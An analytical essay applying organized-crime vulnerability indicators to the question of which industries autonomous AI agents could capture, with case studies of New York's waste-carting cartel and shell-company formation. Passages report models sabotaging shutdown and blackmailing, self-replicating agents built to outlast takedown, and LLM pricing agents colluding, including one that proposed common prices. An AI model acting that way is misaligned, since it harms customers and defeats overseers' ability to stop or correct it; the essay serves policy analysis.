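# Which industries are open to capture by autonomous AI agents

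## How to judge whether an industry is open to capture

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, accounts and money. An AI-run enterprise is a business in which AI agents make the everyday decisions, whoever owns it. Both raise an old worry that someone the law has trouble reaching will enter an ordinary trade, make a living in it and eventually set the terms for everyone else. Criminologists have studied this problem for decades in the case of organized crime. They have compiled lists of vulnerability indicators, which are features of a market that they think make criminal or uncontrolled entry more likely.

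This section distinguishes a foothold, which is a market position that earns enough money to keep an agent running, from capture, which is lasting power over an industry's prices, customers or entry. Most of the indicators are evidence about footholds, though they are easy to mistake for forecasts of capture.

### Albanese's six predictors

In *Predicting the Incidence of Organized Crime* (1987), the criminologist Jay Albanese proposed six predictors of whether organized crime will infiltrate a line of business. He built on a theory of enterprise by another criminologist, Smith, who placed legal and illegal business on one continuum.

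| Predictor | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Few small, financially weak firms | Many small, financially weak firms |
| Customers | Elastic demand | Inelastic demand |
| Regulators | Hard to enter the market | Easy to enter the market |
| Competitors | Monopoly or oligopoly | Open market with many small firms |
| Patronage | Professional managers | Amateurs ill-equipped for business problems |
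| Prior record | No history of organized crime | A history of organized crime |

"Regulators" here means ease of entry, not how well inspectors do their work. "Supply" and "competitors" overlap because both concern small firms, but "supply" adds that the firms are short of money and so cheap to buy or easy to pressure. AI agents have almost no prior record in any industry, but criminals' record can serve as indirect evidence. If criminals have got past an industry's checks before, those checks may be weak.

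Albanese thought the model could tell high-risk situations from low-risk ones, though its predictions would not be very accurate. The *Project ARIEL Final report*, a 2015 study of criminal infiltration in five European countries, found that no other author had applied or developed the model. It also criticized the model for using the same six predictors for every sector, as if the sectors did not differ, but recommended the predictors as starting points for a model. The comparison of industries discusses, near the end, the evidence on whether such indicators predict infiltration at all.

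*The Prediction and Control of Organized Crime* (Albanese, 2001) presents a later risk tool that widens the list to 17 factors, including weak government, poorly trained or corrupt police, and the special skills a crime requires. Each assessment applies only to one activity in one place at one time, and is meaningful only when compared with other places. Albanese gives the example of New York State's 55-cent cigarette tax increase in 2000. Living standards, policing and corruption stayed the same, but the price gap with Virginia suddenly made smuggling worthwhile. Smuggling required no special skills, and many small shopkeepers took part. A market's rating can therefore change suddenly. Many people gained a foothold in the trade, but there is no sign that any of them controlled it.

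### Scanning a whole sector

A six-item list leaves out banks, suppliers, trade associations and much else around a firm. *Legitimate businesses and crime vulnerabilities* (Vander Beken and Van Daele, 2008) applies a broader tool to European waste management. The tool combines economics with criminology to scan an entire sector, and grew out of a Belgian government study of 2001 to 2003 that Tom Vander Beken helped coordinate.

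*Measuring the vulnerability of legal economic sectors for organised crime*, by Hansens, Black and Defruytier, describes a five-phase method for assessing a sector. Researchers first describe the sector and its firms. They then map the sector's surroundings, including political and technological trends and the banks and public bodies that deal with it. Third, they model how a typical firm turns inputs into outputs. Fourth, they score a set of vulnerability indicators twice, once for the sector (the "width scan") and once for how firms work internally (the "depth scan"). Finally, they write recommendations. The indicators cover barriers to entry, the financial health of firms, the nature of the product, the sector's international ties, and the black market alongside the sector. Each indicator gets one of four labels, ranging from very little to very great vulnerability.

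Hansens and colleagues applied the method to the Antwerp diamond trade. The market was full of small firms, with about 2,000 dealers competing on thin margins, but it was still hard to enter. A newcomer needed a lot of capital and the trust of people who all worked within three streets, so the team judged full infiltration by outsiders less likely. But the dealers were financially fragile. Their own funds made up about 3% of their financing, against an average of 30% for Belgian companies, which left them open to offers of illegal money.

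Hansens and colleagues called the scoring phase their study's Achilles heel. No number separates "great" from "very great" vulnerability, so the label depends on the researcher's judgment. They also could not carry out the depth scan, because their indicators were not suited to studying the inside of a firm.

*Vulnerability assessment of economic sectors with regard to organised crime* (Klima, 2008), which presents a later version of the method, starts from the opportunities in the economic environment and considers the perpetrator later. This makes the approach useful for AI agents, because those opportunities exist whoever the entrant is. However, some of the old indicators assume a human entrant and need additions.

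### The four main indicators

Ease of entry is how little money, skill, time and permission a new firm needs to start trading. An industry that someone can join with $500 and an afternoon's paperwork is far easier to enter than one that requires $500,000 of equipment and a year's wait for a licence.

A fragmented market has many small firms, none with a large share. Economists measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it scores above that. A market of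 300 equal firms, each with a third of one percent, scores about 33.

The index is accurate only if firms under common control are counted as one. Suppose one operator secretly runs 100 of those 300 firms. Its true share is a third of the market, which adds 1,111 to the index, and the 200 independent firms add 22. The market is then moderately concentrated at about 1,133, but anyone working from the company register would still calculate 33. This gap matters more for AI-run enterprises than it did for family firms, because one owner could run many copies of an agent under many company names.

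Demand is inelastic when it falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. If a 10% price rise loses 2% of sales, revenue rises by 7.8% (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078). If the same rise loses 15% of sales, revenue falls by 6.5%. These figures describe the whole market. One firm among 300 that raises its price by 10% will lose customers to the other 299, however badly those customers need the service. The gain from inelastic demand goes to whoever can raise the price across the whole market, so of the four indicators it is the most relevant to capture.

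The fourth indicator is a weak regulator, one that detects few breaches or punishes them lightly. If a breach earns a trader $10,000 and carries a fine of $50,000, it is unprofitable on average when the regulator catches one offender in four (an expected fine of $12,500), but profitable when it catches one in ten (an expected fine of $5,000). Good laws don't protect an industry if they are poorly enforced. In Antwerp, the Belgian researchers thought the legislation sound but gave their worst label to the efficiency of inspections.

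These indicators can conflict. Easy entry helps a newcomer get into a market, but it also helps later competitors. If an operator charges well above cost, competitors will enter until the extra income is gone. Economists call this income rent, meaning what a firm earns beyond what it would earn under competition. Keeping it requires keeping others out, as a cartel did for decades in New York's waste trade. Without some equivalent, an AI agent in a fragmented market with easy entry could earn only a modest income.

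### From a foothold to capture

New York's garment industry was open to capture because every firm depended on one service, trucking, being on time. According to Albanese, organized crime kept its influence there through the trucking companies and the drivers' unions, because designer clothes lose their value if they reach the shops late. That influence outlasted the people who first held it. Two members of the Gambino family pleaded guilty to antitrust charges in 1992, agreed to pay $12 million and left the industry, and a monitor spent five years on reforms. A year after the monitor left, prosecutors charged others with collecting several hundred thousand dollars a year from contractors and designers in return for labor peace.

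Most criminal entry into legitimate businesses stops short of taking over a market. *Organised Crime Infiltration of Legitimate Businesses in Europe* (Savona and Berlusconi, 2015), the ARIEL study, defines infiltration as putting money or people into a legitimate business in order to take part in its decisions. By this definition, infiltration happens in a single firm. Criminal groups in the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom entered firms mainly to commit fraud, while control of a local market was a motive in some of the Italian cases. The infiltrated companies were also less profitable than comparable ones, although the difference was statistically significant on only one profit measure and criminals may have falsified the accounts. If groups with money, contacts and a willingness to use violence seldom took over a market, a foothold alone is poor evidence that an AI agent will.

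Agents might also capture an industry without threats, through firm size or pricing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, attributes the usual limits on a firm's growth to people communicating slowly and shirking. A firm of AI agents could copy an improvement to every agent at once, so its costs might keep falling as it grew, which would favor a few large firms. The survey also reports that pricing algorithms have learned to hold prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude, both in laboratory experiments and in the German retail petrol market. The evidence on pricing is firmer because it includes a real market, while the argument about firm size is still mostly theoretical.

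Market capture is different from regulatory capture, in which firms control their regulator. A licensing board that protects the firms it licenses has been captured, even if none of those firms could set a price alone. A cartel can control a market even under an honest regulator, if the regulator lacks the evidence to act. Each kind of capture often makes the other easier, but they need different remedies.

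An industry can have many small sellers and still be controlled by a gatekeeper, which is a platform, bank or public body that decides who may trade and can expel a trader. If an online marketplace has 10,000 equal sellers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index among them is 1, about as fragmented as a market can be. But all of them sell through one company, which sets the fees, ranks the offers and can close an account within a minute. If customers have no other marketplace, the index among platforms is 10,000, its maximum. A newcomer can start selling within a day, but any lasting power over prices or entry belongs to the platform, much as it once belonged to whoever controlled the garment trucks.

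Expulsion works only if the gatekeeper recognizes a trader who comes back. Merchants' clubs used names and records to shut out cheats long before modern regulators existed. AI agents still had no such identity and registration systems when Hadfield and Koh wrote in December 2025, and the two warn that an agent might be able to erase or falsify its own record.

### Three kinds of entrant

Criminologists could assume that a person stood behind the infiltrating firm. With AI agents there are three cases to keep apart.

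A criminal may be using the agent as a tool. The older literature then applies with few changes, because there is someone to investigate and arrest. Alternatively, the agent may be unsupervised because its owner has lost interest, died or lost access, and it carries on with its last instructions. It may break no law, and when it does cause harm, there may be nobody within reach to pay for it. Finally, the agent may act against its owner's instructions, in which case the owner may be the first to report it.

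*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that can pay for their own operation and carry on without human involvement. It covers criminal and abandoned agents but not disobedient ones, because it assumes that an agent keeps to the goals its developer set. The evidence on disobedient agents comes from tests of models. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to switch it off, and Anthropic's report that Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests suggest that a model may resist an instruction. Keeping a business alive against the will of its owner, who usually holds the passwords and the bank account, is much harder.

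An agent can also move from one category to another. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with an honest purpose, left alone to maximize revenue, may find that illegal or borderline work pays better and drift towards it. They think safety training lowers that risk but doesn't remove it. The law isn't ready for such drift either. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent.

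### When an agent pays its own way

Whatever its origin, an agent without a sponsor has to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues state the break-even condition as follows:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the expected revenue over some period, such as a week. Inference is the cost of running the AI model, tools are outside software and services, and cloud is rented computing and storage. Transactions are payment fees, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. If the model costs a dollar an hour, roughly the figure Qu and colleagues quote for one cheap system, running it all day costs $24. Tools might add $3, cloud $4, fees $1 and retries $8. The agent would need to earn an average of $40 a day to cover these costs.

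The formula leaves out start-up money, refunds, fines, pay for human helpers, and funds that a platform freezes. An agent could meet the condition and still fail the first time a platform froze a month's revenue. To judge whether agents earn enough in practice, we have to look at the shops and app businesses they have run.

The paper arranges agents on four levels. At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can stop the agent by shutting down the process. A level 2 agent controls its own funds and breaks even, but it still depends on a particular host or account, and losing that host or account stops it however much money it has. A level 3 agent can set up copies of itself elsewhere, and it persists if new copies appear faster than others can take them down. A level 4 agent also revises its own methods and code as conditions change. Qu and colleagues acknowledged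 in April 2026 that no agent had reached full independence, but they argue that one could soon, because an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow niche, and perhaps only occasionally.

Level 2 corresponds closely to a foothold, but none of the levels measures capture. A level 4 agent might be very hard to switch off and still have no more influence over prices than a street vendor, because it can break even without earning economic rent.

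### Three further questions, and the ratings

The older indicators leave out three matters that hardly arose while every entrant was human.

One criterion is whether the work can be done remotely. An agent can write a report or file a form, but it can't do physical work such as lifting bins itself. Agents can now hire people for physical tasks through some platforms, but this costs money, and each person hired is a possible witness.

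Another test is whether an agent can receive payment without a named person. Banks check their customers' identities, and an agent has no legal identity of its own. A cryptocurrency wallet can be controlled by anyone who holds its digital key, which is why Qu and colleagues consider such wallets essential to an agent's independence. If an industry pays only into verified bank accounts, the agent has to rely on a human or a company.

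The last question is who can expel the trader, and whether they would notice a reason to. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers, platforms and governments affects how common independent agents become but cannot rule them out. That may be right, but for a particular industry, how common they become is most of what matters, and a single alert gatekeeper can make a great difference to that.

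Each of the eight cases below ends with a grade of low, medium or high for each of the four indicators and a brief answer to each of the three questions.

| Point | What makes the industry more open |
|---|---|
| Ease of entry | Little money, skill, time or permission needed |
| Fragmentation | Many small firms that decide independently |
| Inelastic demand | Customers keep buying after a price rise |
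| Weak regulator | Rare detection or light penalties |
| Remote work | Software can do the whole job |
| Payment | Money can arrive without a named person |
| Expulsion | Nobody can remove the trader, or nobody is looking |

Grades of low, medium and high are probably enough, and Albanese thought such an assessment might need nothing more. Combining the grades into a total or an average would mislead, because easy entry makes a foothold more likely but capture harder to keep, and a strong gatekeeper can cancel out high grades on everything else. Transcrime, the Italian research center behind ARIEL, did use an average in its model for the province of Trento, which put measures such as bankruptcies and the share of tiny firms on a scale up to 100.

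## Waste collection in New York

For about forty years, a shop or office in New York could not choose who took away its garbage. Private haulers, known locally as carters, had divided the city's businesses among themselves, and members of the Mafia enforced the division. The trade had most of the features on Albanese's list of predictors. Unlike most infiltrated industries, it was fully captured, with the carters controlling prices, customers and entry.

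City trucks collect household waste. In 1956 the city stopped collecting from businesses, which put about 52,000 new customers on the private market, as Jacobs and Hortis recount in *New York City as Organized Crime Fighter* (1998). The same year, it told its Department of Consumer Affairs to license carters and cap their prices, because officials already suspected that racketeers ran the trade.

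In *Regulating Rackets* (1984), the economist Peter Reuter counted about 300 firms with a total of about 800 trucks. The largest had fewer than 20 trucks, and a fifth of the firms had only one. He found no significant economic barrier to entry, yet almost no firms had entered since 1956. The three national waste companies, which had grown by buying small haulers nationwide, stayed out of New York. Each customer had only one possible supplier, even though the market was very fragmented, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 33 if the firms were equal in size.

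### What the cartel was worth

Carters regularly sold customers to one another. The Department of Consumer Affairs had to approve each sale, so its files recorded the prices. Sellers said they were selling goodwill, much as a retiring doctor does when selling a practice. Reuter used two sales to show that this could not be true.

In June 1979, Triboro bought 149 customers in northern Manhattan. Many of them complained about its service, and in December arsonists burned three of Triboro's trucks. Triboro then sold the customers to another carting firm, Inwood, for about $214,000, or 25 times their monthly payments. Triboro had very little goodwill to sell, because it had served the customers for only a few months and many were unhappy. Inwood told a hearing that it had bought the "exclusive right to serve" them, and both firms said this was normal in the trade.

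The second seller, New York Carting, had pleaded guilty to charges involving bribes to its customers' purchasing agents and was about to lose its licence. Its trucks, containers and other equipment were worth less than $1 million, but the company sold for more than $10 million. Many of its customer accounts sold for about 40 times their monthly billings. In a competitive market, a rival could have waited six months for the firm to close and then signed up the same customers without paying for them.

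From these prices Reuter estimated the cartel's rent. He assumed that a customer in a competitive market might sell for 10 times monthly billings, which he thought much too generous. New York carters paid at least 40 times. The extra 30 months' billings was the price of not having to compete. He put the whole industry's billings in 1980 at $120 million, or $10 million a month, and assumed that carters wanted a 12% return before tax on what they had paid:

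(40 − 10) × $10 million = $300 million

$300 million × 12% = $36 million a year

$36 million ÷ $120 million = 30% of billings

Reuter considered this a lower bound. If customers were worth nothing in a competitive market, the same method would give $48 million, or 40% of billings. But the estimate could also be too high, because Reuter believed that carters hid much of their revenue. A customer recorded as selling for 40 months' billings would then have sold for fewer months of what it really paid. If true billings were a third higher than recorded, and the $120 million already included the hidden part, the multiple would be 30 and the rent $24 million, or 20% of billings. Even 20% is a lot for an industry in which anyone with a truck could, in principle, compete.

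Most of the money went to the carters. Reuter concluded in *The value of a bad reputation* (1982) that racketeers had started the agreement through a union they controlled, but had since taken a secondary role as its enforcers.

### How 300 firms kept an agreement

Under the basic rule, a customer belonged to whichever carter had served the address first. A grievance committee of the local trade association decided disputes after examining the carters' records. In 1974 the Brooklyn district attorney reported that a Mafia member sat on one such committee. The Mafia member usually had no stake in the outcome, and Reuter's informants thought most of the rulings were fair.

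A carter who lost a dispute over a customer had to return the customer, hand over another of similar value, or pay compensation. By the 1990s the going rate was 30 to 35 times the customer's monthly payments, according to Jacobs and Hortis. A carter who took a customer worth $1,000 a month could therefore owe $30,000 or more, which removed the incentive to take customers from other carters.

The racketeers had other ways to deal with a carter who ignored the rules. In 1957 a Senate committee found that they had used a local of the Teamsters union to discipline carters. They had also set up "whip" companies, which took a defector's customers by offering artificially low prices. The threat of violence backed up these methods, though the cartel seldom had to carry it out. One informant told Reuter that in two decades he had never heard of a carter disobeying the cartel's committee.

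Outsiders stayed away largely because of the industry's reputation. They feared for their trucks and their customers, and had reason to. The Brooklyn district attorney's office met with retaliation when it set up an undercover carting firm in 1972. The reputation also deterred honest companies because any firm that did well in New York carting would appear to have Mafia ties. Reuter counted fourteen criminal investigations of the industry in the city and its suburbs since 1956. He suspected that the headlines had helped the cartel by frightening off competitors, though he acknowledged that this was conjecture. It is consistent with the rise in sale prices, from perhaps 10 times monthly billings in the late 1950s to as much as 50 times in the most recent sales.

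### Why licensing and price ceilings failed

The Department of Consumer Affairs set its price ceiling by estimating the average cost of hauling a cubic yard and adding 10.9% for profit. At that margin, a customer who paid $100 a month would bring in $132 a year in profit. Carters were paying $4,000 for each such customer. A profit of $132 would have been a return of about 3% on that price, so their real profits must have been much higher.

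The ceiling limited the price of a cubic yard, but few customers knew how many yards they threw away. New York Carting billed one hotel for 213 cubic yards a month, while the hotel's owner, a former civil engineer, calculated that it produced 48. Carters also concealed income, which made the department's cost figures unreliable. Jacobs and Hortis argue that the ceiling became the cartel's standard price because the department routinely approved large increases and assumed that every carter would charge the maximum. The department also approved and recorded sales of customers, which created an official register of the cartel's property rights.

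Licensing could have been a serious threat, because the department could refuse anyone who lacked "good character". After prosecutors indicted 55 carting firms in Brooklyn in 1974, the department renewed their licences and fined them $500 a truck, less than 1% of what the district attorney said they overcharged in a year. One official explained that the city hadn't wanted "price wars and chaos in the industry". This regulatory capture helped the firms keep control of the market, although it may have owed more to timidity than to corruption.

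Prosecution alone did not work either. The New York State Bar Association's *Report and Recommendations on Reforming the Carting Industry in New York City* (1995) pointed out that courts often gave light sentences and that the industry could replace any racketeer who went to prison. As long as carters had the same reasons to collude, they would look for another enforcer.

### Why easy entry calls for an enforcer

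The Bar Association argued that racketeers do best where firms have a strong incentive to form a cartel but find it hard to do so. Inelastic demand provides the incentive. Easy entry makes a cartel hard to form, and so does a large number of firms, because three companies can watch one another but among 300 somebody will always be tempted to cut prices.

*Conspiracy among the many* (Gambetta and Reuter, 1996) compared legitimate industries in Sicily and the United States and concluded that the mafia sells a solution to this problem. Its most important service is to enforce, for a fee, agreements that divide a market among independent firms. In Gambetta and Reuter's account, the main beneficiaries are often the owners of the coerced firms, although racketeers also work as thugs for a single monopolist or extort businesses that would rather be left alone. The division of profits in New York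 supports this account, as does the carters' willingness to pay 40 months' billings for a place in the arrangement.

In *Organizing Crime*, Leeson and Rogers apply similar reasoning to trades that are criminal from the start. They argue that when a trade is cheap to enter, competition will eliminate the profit unless the participants collude, and collusion needs a credible punishment. Criminals can punish with violence. But if every member of a cartel may punish every other, one mistake can start a war, so they give that power to a boss. The boss may then abuse it, so a hierarchy is worth having only where competition would otherwise be strong.

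Leeson and Rogers mainly contrast the Sicilian Mafia with Caribbean pirates. Selling protection in Sicily takes little more than a gun, and Mafia families have bosses, captains and soldiers. Piracy needed an armed ship and a crew, which averaged about 80, so 2,400 pirates made up only about 30 competing firms. Pirates elected their captains and could vote them out. A third example, heroin, is a better test because it involves the same organization in a different trade. Refining the drug required laboratories and scarce chemists. When Mafia members moved into heroin in the 1970s, they worked more independently, often with outsiders and without asking a boss. Leeson and Rogers admit that police pressure may also have weakened the hierarchy. All three examples fit the idea that easy entry makes profits hard to protect, though they are too few to establish a general law.

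Easy entry would erode an AI agent's profit in the same way. If a customer pays a cartel $1,000 a month for a service that costs $700 to provide, including a normal profit, a newcomer can offer $850 and still earn $150 of rent. If nobody stops the next entrant, it can offer $750 and earn $50, and the price soon falls close to $700. The first agent to enter may do well for a few months, but then it needs a way to keep out the agents that follow.

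### What could replace violence

A criminal who uses an AI agent can still supply the violence himself, but an agent without such a backer would need another kind of enforcement.

Software could do the committee's monitoring. Programs that track prices can detect a discount within minutes, whereas carters had to argue over old ledgers. Punishment is harder. Agents could imitate the whip companies by undercutting anyone who broke an agreement, but they would lose money doing it. If service costs $700 and the punisher charges $600, it loses $5,000 a month on 50 customers taken from a defector. Losing those customers might ruin a carter with loans to repay on his trucks, but it would do much less harm to a rival agent that costs $40 a day to run and can shut down for a month and come back. The punisher would also have to repeat the undercutting for each newcomer.

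An operator that owns 100 agent-run companies writes their instructions, so it can stop them competing with one another without threats. It would have the hierarchy that Leeson and Rogers describe, but without the violence. Companies outside the group could still undercut it.

Agents may also collude without any enforcer when there are few of them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent had access to past prices and its own results, and had instructions to maximize its profit. The agents were not told to collude and could not send each other messages, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and were lower when it reminded the agents that undercutting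 a competitor usually sells more. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, reported more open collusion in a simulation where agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors. They agreed, and the price of a bottle of water rose to $3. This single episode shows that such a deal can happen, but not how often.

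Neither experiment let new sellers in when prices rose, so neither tested the problem that the carters needed the Mafia to solve. The number of sellers also seems to matter. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues used simpler programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. Two sellers captured about 85% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, three captured 64%, and four captured 56%. These results can't be extended to 300 firms with any confidence, but they show collusion weakening as sellers are added. The German petrol market, the real-world example that Hadfield and Koh cite in their survey, is also partly protected from new competitors, because each one needs a roadside site. Collusion by software therefore looks most plausible where something else already limits the number of sellers.

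### How the city broke the cartel

The cartel fell after prosecutors, a large competitor and a new regulator attacked it within a few years of each other. The Manhattan district attorney's investigation began with a carter who had won a customer by charging less and refused to give the customer back. Someone set fire to his truck, and he reported it. A detective then posed as his relative and manager for three years, recording conversations with cartel members.

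Browning-Ferris Industries, a national waste company, entered the city in the early 1990s. Philip Angell, who led the effort and so had an interest in how it was portrayed, described it in *Competition vs. Corruption* (1996). Less than two months after the company began looking for customers, someone left a dog's head for its local representative with a note that read "Welcome to New York". Two thirds of the customers it signed up backed out after a visit from their existing carter. The company let an undercover agent pose as one of its employees, and in June 1995 the district attorney announced charges against 23 firms, 17 people and four trade associations. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty.

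Angell also reported that some local firms had begun to haul waste for free, hoping to drive out everyone else and then raise prices. As the threat of violence faded, the carters had turned to the method that would be most readily available to software, but it did not save them.

In 1996 the City Council created the Trade Waste Commission, with 30 police detectives assigned to it and a budget of about $2.5 million. The commission could refuse a licence because of a carter's convictions or links to organized crime. The new law also let customers cancel existing contracts at 30 days' notice, which ended the carters' property rights over their customers. Of 212 firms that applied for an exemption, 40 received one. The commission required carters to submit lists of their customers, made the lists available to other licensed firms, and encouraged businesses to get at least four bids. These measures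 succeeded where forty years of licensing had failed because they made it easier for a competitor to win a customer.

Jacobs and Hortis report that the average price fell from $14.70 per cubic yard under the cartel to $8.70 in 1997, a drop of 41%. Competition had pushed prices well below the new legal maximum of $11.74.

| Customer | Yearly bill before | Yearly bill after |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center | $3 million | $600,000 |
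| Columbia Presbyterian Hospital | $1.2 million | $480,000 |
| 26 Federal Plaza | $369,000 | $130,000 |

The average fall was larger than the 30% of billings that Reuter had estimated as rent, as expected if his figure was a lower bound. But the two figures are seventeen years apart, and some of the fall may have come from more efficient collection. The effects of the prosecutions, the national companies and the commission also can't be separated, because all three arrived at almost the same time. Prosecution had changed very little in 1974, when customers could not switch to another company as they could in the 1990s.

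### Three carters to a zone

Competition brought different problems. More than 50 carters might serve a single neighborhood, and drivers sped and ran red lights to finish long, overlapping routes. Private garbage trucks were involved in at least 43 deaths between 2010 and May 2019, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Review of the Department of Sanitation’s Commercial Waste Zone Request for Proposals*. A 2019 law divided the city into 20 zones and allowed at most three contracted carters in each. Duggan and Meyer reported in *Tuesday's Headlines* (2026) that ten zones were running as of December 1, 2026, and that officials expected the rest by the end of 2027.

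The city has thus closed the market that it spent the 1990s opening. More than 90 carters held licences, and the Department of Sanitation chose 18 of them. Four companies received over 70% of the places. CBS News' *Some NYC carters say sanitation overhaul threatens their livelihood* describes a family firm, founded in 1945, that will have to stop collecting commercial waste when the zones reach its customers. A zone with three equal carters would score about 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, far above the level that American authorities call highly concentrated. The number of carters could fall further because they are merging. Waste Dive quotes the sanitation commissioner as saying that the city has to take this into account so that businesses still have three carters to choose from.

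The main protection against overcharging is now a maximum rate in each carter's contract with the city. In the Staten Island zone, one carter's maximum was more than double another's, and the Comptroller's auditors found no explanation for the difference in the proposals. A business that fails to choose a carter by the deadline gets one at the maximum rate, according to the New York City Department of Sanitation's *Rollout Schedule and Info Sessions*. It is too early to say how the zones have affected prices overall. The first had been running for only six months when the department compiled its *Commercial Waste Zone Annual Report* for the year to June 2025 and said it could not yet compare one year with another.

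An AI agent would find it very hard to enter this market as a new carter. The greater risk is that the three carters in a zone might hand their pricing to software. Pricing programs have colluded in experiments under the same conditions, with few sellers and no threat from newcomers. There is no evidence that this has happened in New York. Carters must file their customer contracts with the department, a safeguard its predecessor lacked, so officials can see the prices that businesses actually pay.

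The ratings below compare the market in 1980 with the zones already in operation.

| Point | 1980 | Zones in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | High on cost, but low in practice because of the cartel | Low: a carter needs a licence and a city contract |
| Fragmentation | High on paper | Low |
| Inelastic demand | High | High |
| Weak regulator | High | Medium: closer monitoring, but several winners had poor safety records |
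| Can software do the whole job? | No | No: it can handle sales, routes and billing, but needs trucks and crews |
| Can money arrive without a named person? | Often, since many small businesses paid in cash | Hardly: customers sign contracts with approved firms |
| Who can expel a trader? | The cartel in practice, the city in theory | The city, which licenses carters and awards the zones |

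## Company formation and shell companies

In many places, creating a company takes only a form and a small fee, and an AI agent can fill in the form. A company can sign contracts, hold money and own property in its own name. One operator could also register many companies and pose as separate competitors. The trade in new companies therefore matters both as an industry an agent might enter and as a supplier to agents entering other industries.

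A shell company is a registered company with no real business of its own. Many people have lawful reasons to own one, such as holding a building or an investment. Shell companies become a problem when nobody can trace the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company.

### A cheap product with many sellers

Formation firms prepare and file the papers for a new company, then sell the company to a customer. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, explain that many countries do not regulate these firms, so anyone can sell companies and no complete list of sellers exists. For an experiment in 2010 and 2011, researchers searched the web country by country and found 3,773 sellers. The United States had 1,785, other members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) had 444, offshore financial centers had 505, and developing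 countries had 1,039. If all these firms were the same size, the market would score less than 3 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration on which a monopoly scores 10,000.

Setting up a shell company costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days. The official fee is often a small part of the cost. Companies House, the British registry, has charged £100 for an online incorporation since February 2026.

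That fee doubled from £50 to £100 in February. According to Lancashire Business View's *New business barometer shows surge in UK software and AI company formation* (2026), which relies on a formation firm's figures, British formations in the first quarter of 2026 were 3.3% lower than a year earlier. If the higher fee caused the whole fall, it still raised revenue by 93% (2 × 0.967 = 1.93). This estimate is rough, because January's customers paid the old fee and identity checks had begun two months before. But demand looks very inelastic, probably because £100 is a small part of the cost of starting a business. The registry collects the gain because nobody else can register a British company, whereas a formation firm that doubled its own charge would lose customers to competitors.

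Sellers have little reason to ask who the buyer is. Suppose a firm earns $300 on each company it sells, and asking for a passport puts off one customer in five. Asking then costs the firm an average of $60 per customer. If a regulator catches one improper sale in 1,000 and fines the seller $10,000, not asking costs an average of $10. Any harm the company later does falls on strangers, often in another country. One seller advertised that a customer could use a corporation as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy".

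Selling a company that criminals go on to use is sometimes legal. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes GT Group, a New Zealand firm that set up companies which criminals used to launder money for the Sinaloa drug cartel. A court convicted one person of 74 counts of giving a false address, but quickly discharged her because she knew of no other crimes. The rest of the firm's conduct was legal in New Zealand.

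### What 7,146 emails found

The researchers compiled their list of sellers for an experiment also called *Global Shell Games*. It tested whether formation firms identified a company's beneficial owner, as required by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that writes the standards against money laundering.

The researchers wrote to firms as 21 invented consultants from countries that ranged from low to high risk. In each email, they gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as limiting liability, paying less tax and keeping business confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. They assigned the customer profiles at random so that any difference in the replies would reflect the customer and not the choice of firm. They approached each firm twice, at least three months apart.

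They counted a reply as compliant if the seller wanted a certified copy of a photo identity document, usually a passport, and as partly compliant if an uncertified copy was enough. A seller who wanted no identification at all was non-compliant. Findley and colleagues give these results, with the two kinds of compliant reply combined here:

| Outcome | All countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
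| No reply | 4,365 (61%) | 2,336 (78%) |
| Refused the business | 747 (10%) | 324 (11%) |
| Asked for identification | 1,418 (20%) | 62 (2%) |
| Offered a company without identification | 616 (9%) | 274 (9%) |
| Emails sent | 7,146 | 2,996 |

Of the 2,781 replies, 22% offered a company without identification. Among sellers who were willing to do business, the share was 30%.

The researchers also calculated how many sellers a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company. The worldwide figure was between 11 and 12 (7,146 ÷ 616). It was more than 25 in offshore centers, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in OECD countries. Compliance was lowest in the rich countries that had written the rule and highest in the tax havens they had criticized for years. Findley and colleagues accept that pressure from rich countries may explain why the havens had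 improved.

How American firms compare with others depends on whether one counts all emails or only replies from firms willing to sell. Emails to American firms produced an untraceable company 9% of the time, compared with 8% for firms elsewhere. But of the 336 replies from American firms that were willing to sell, 82% required no identification, compared with 20% elsewhere. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by a research network, reports that only 9 of 1,722 American firms asked for proper identification. Most American firms never replied, probably because they served only local customers, so it is unknown what identification they would have required.

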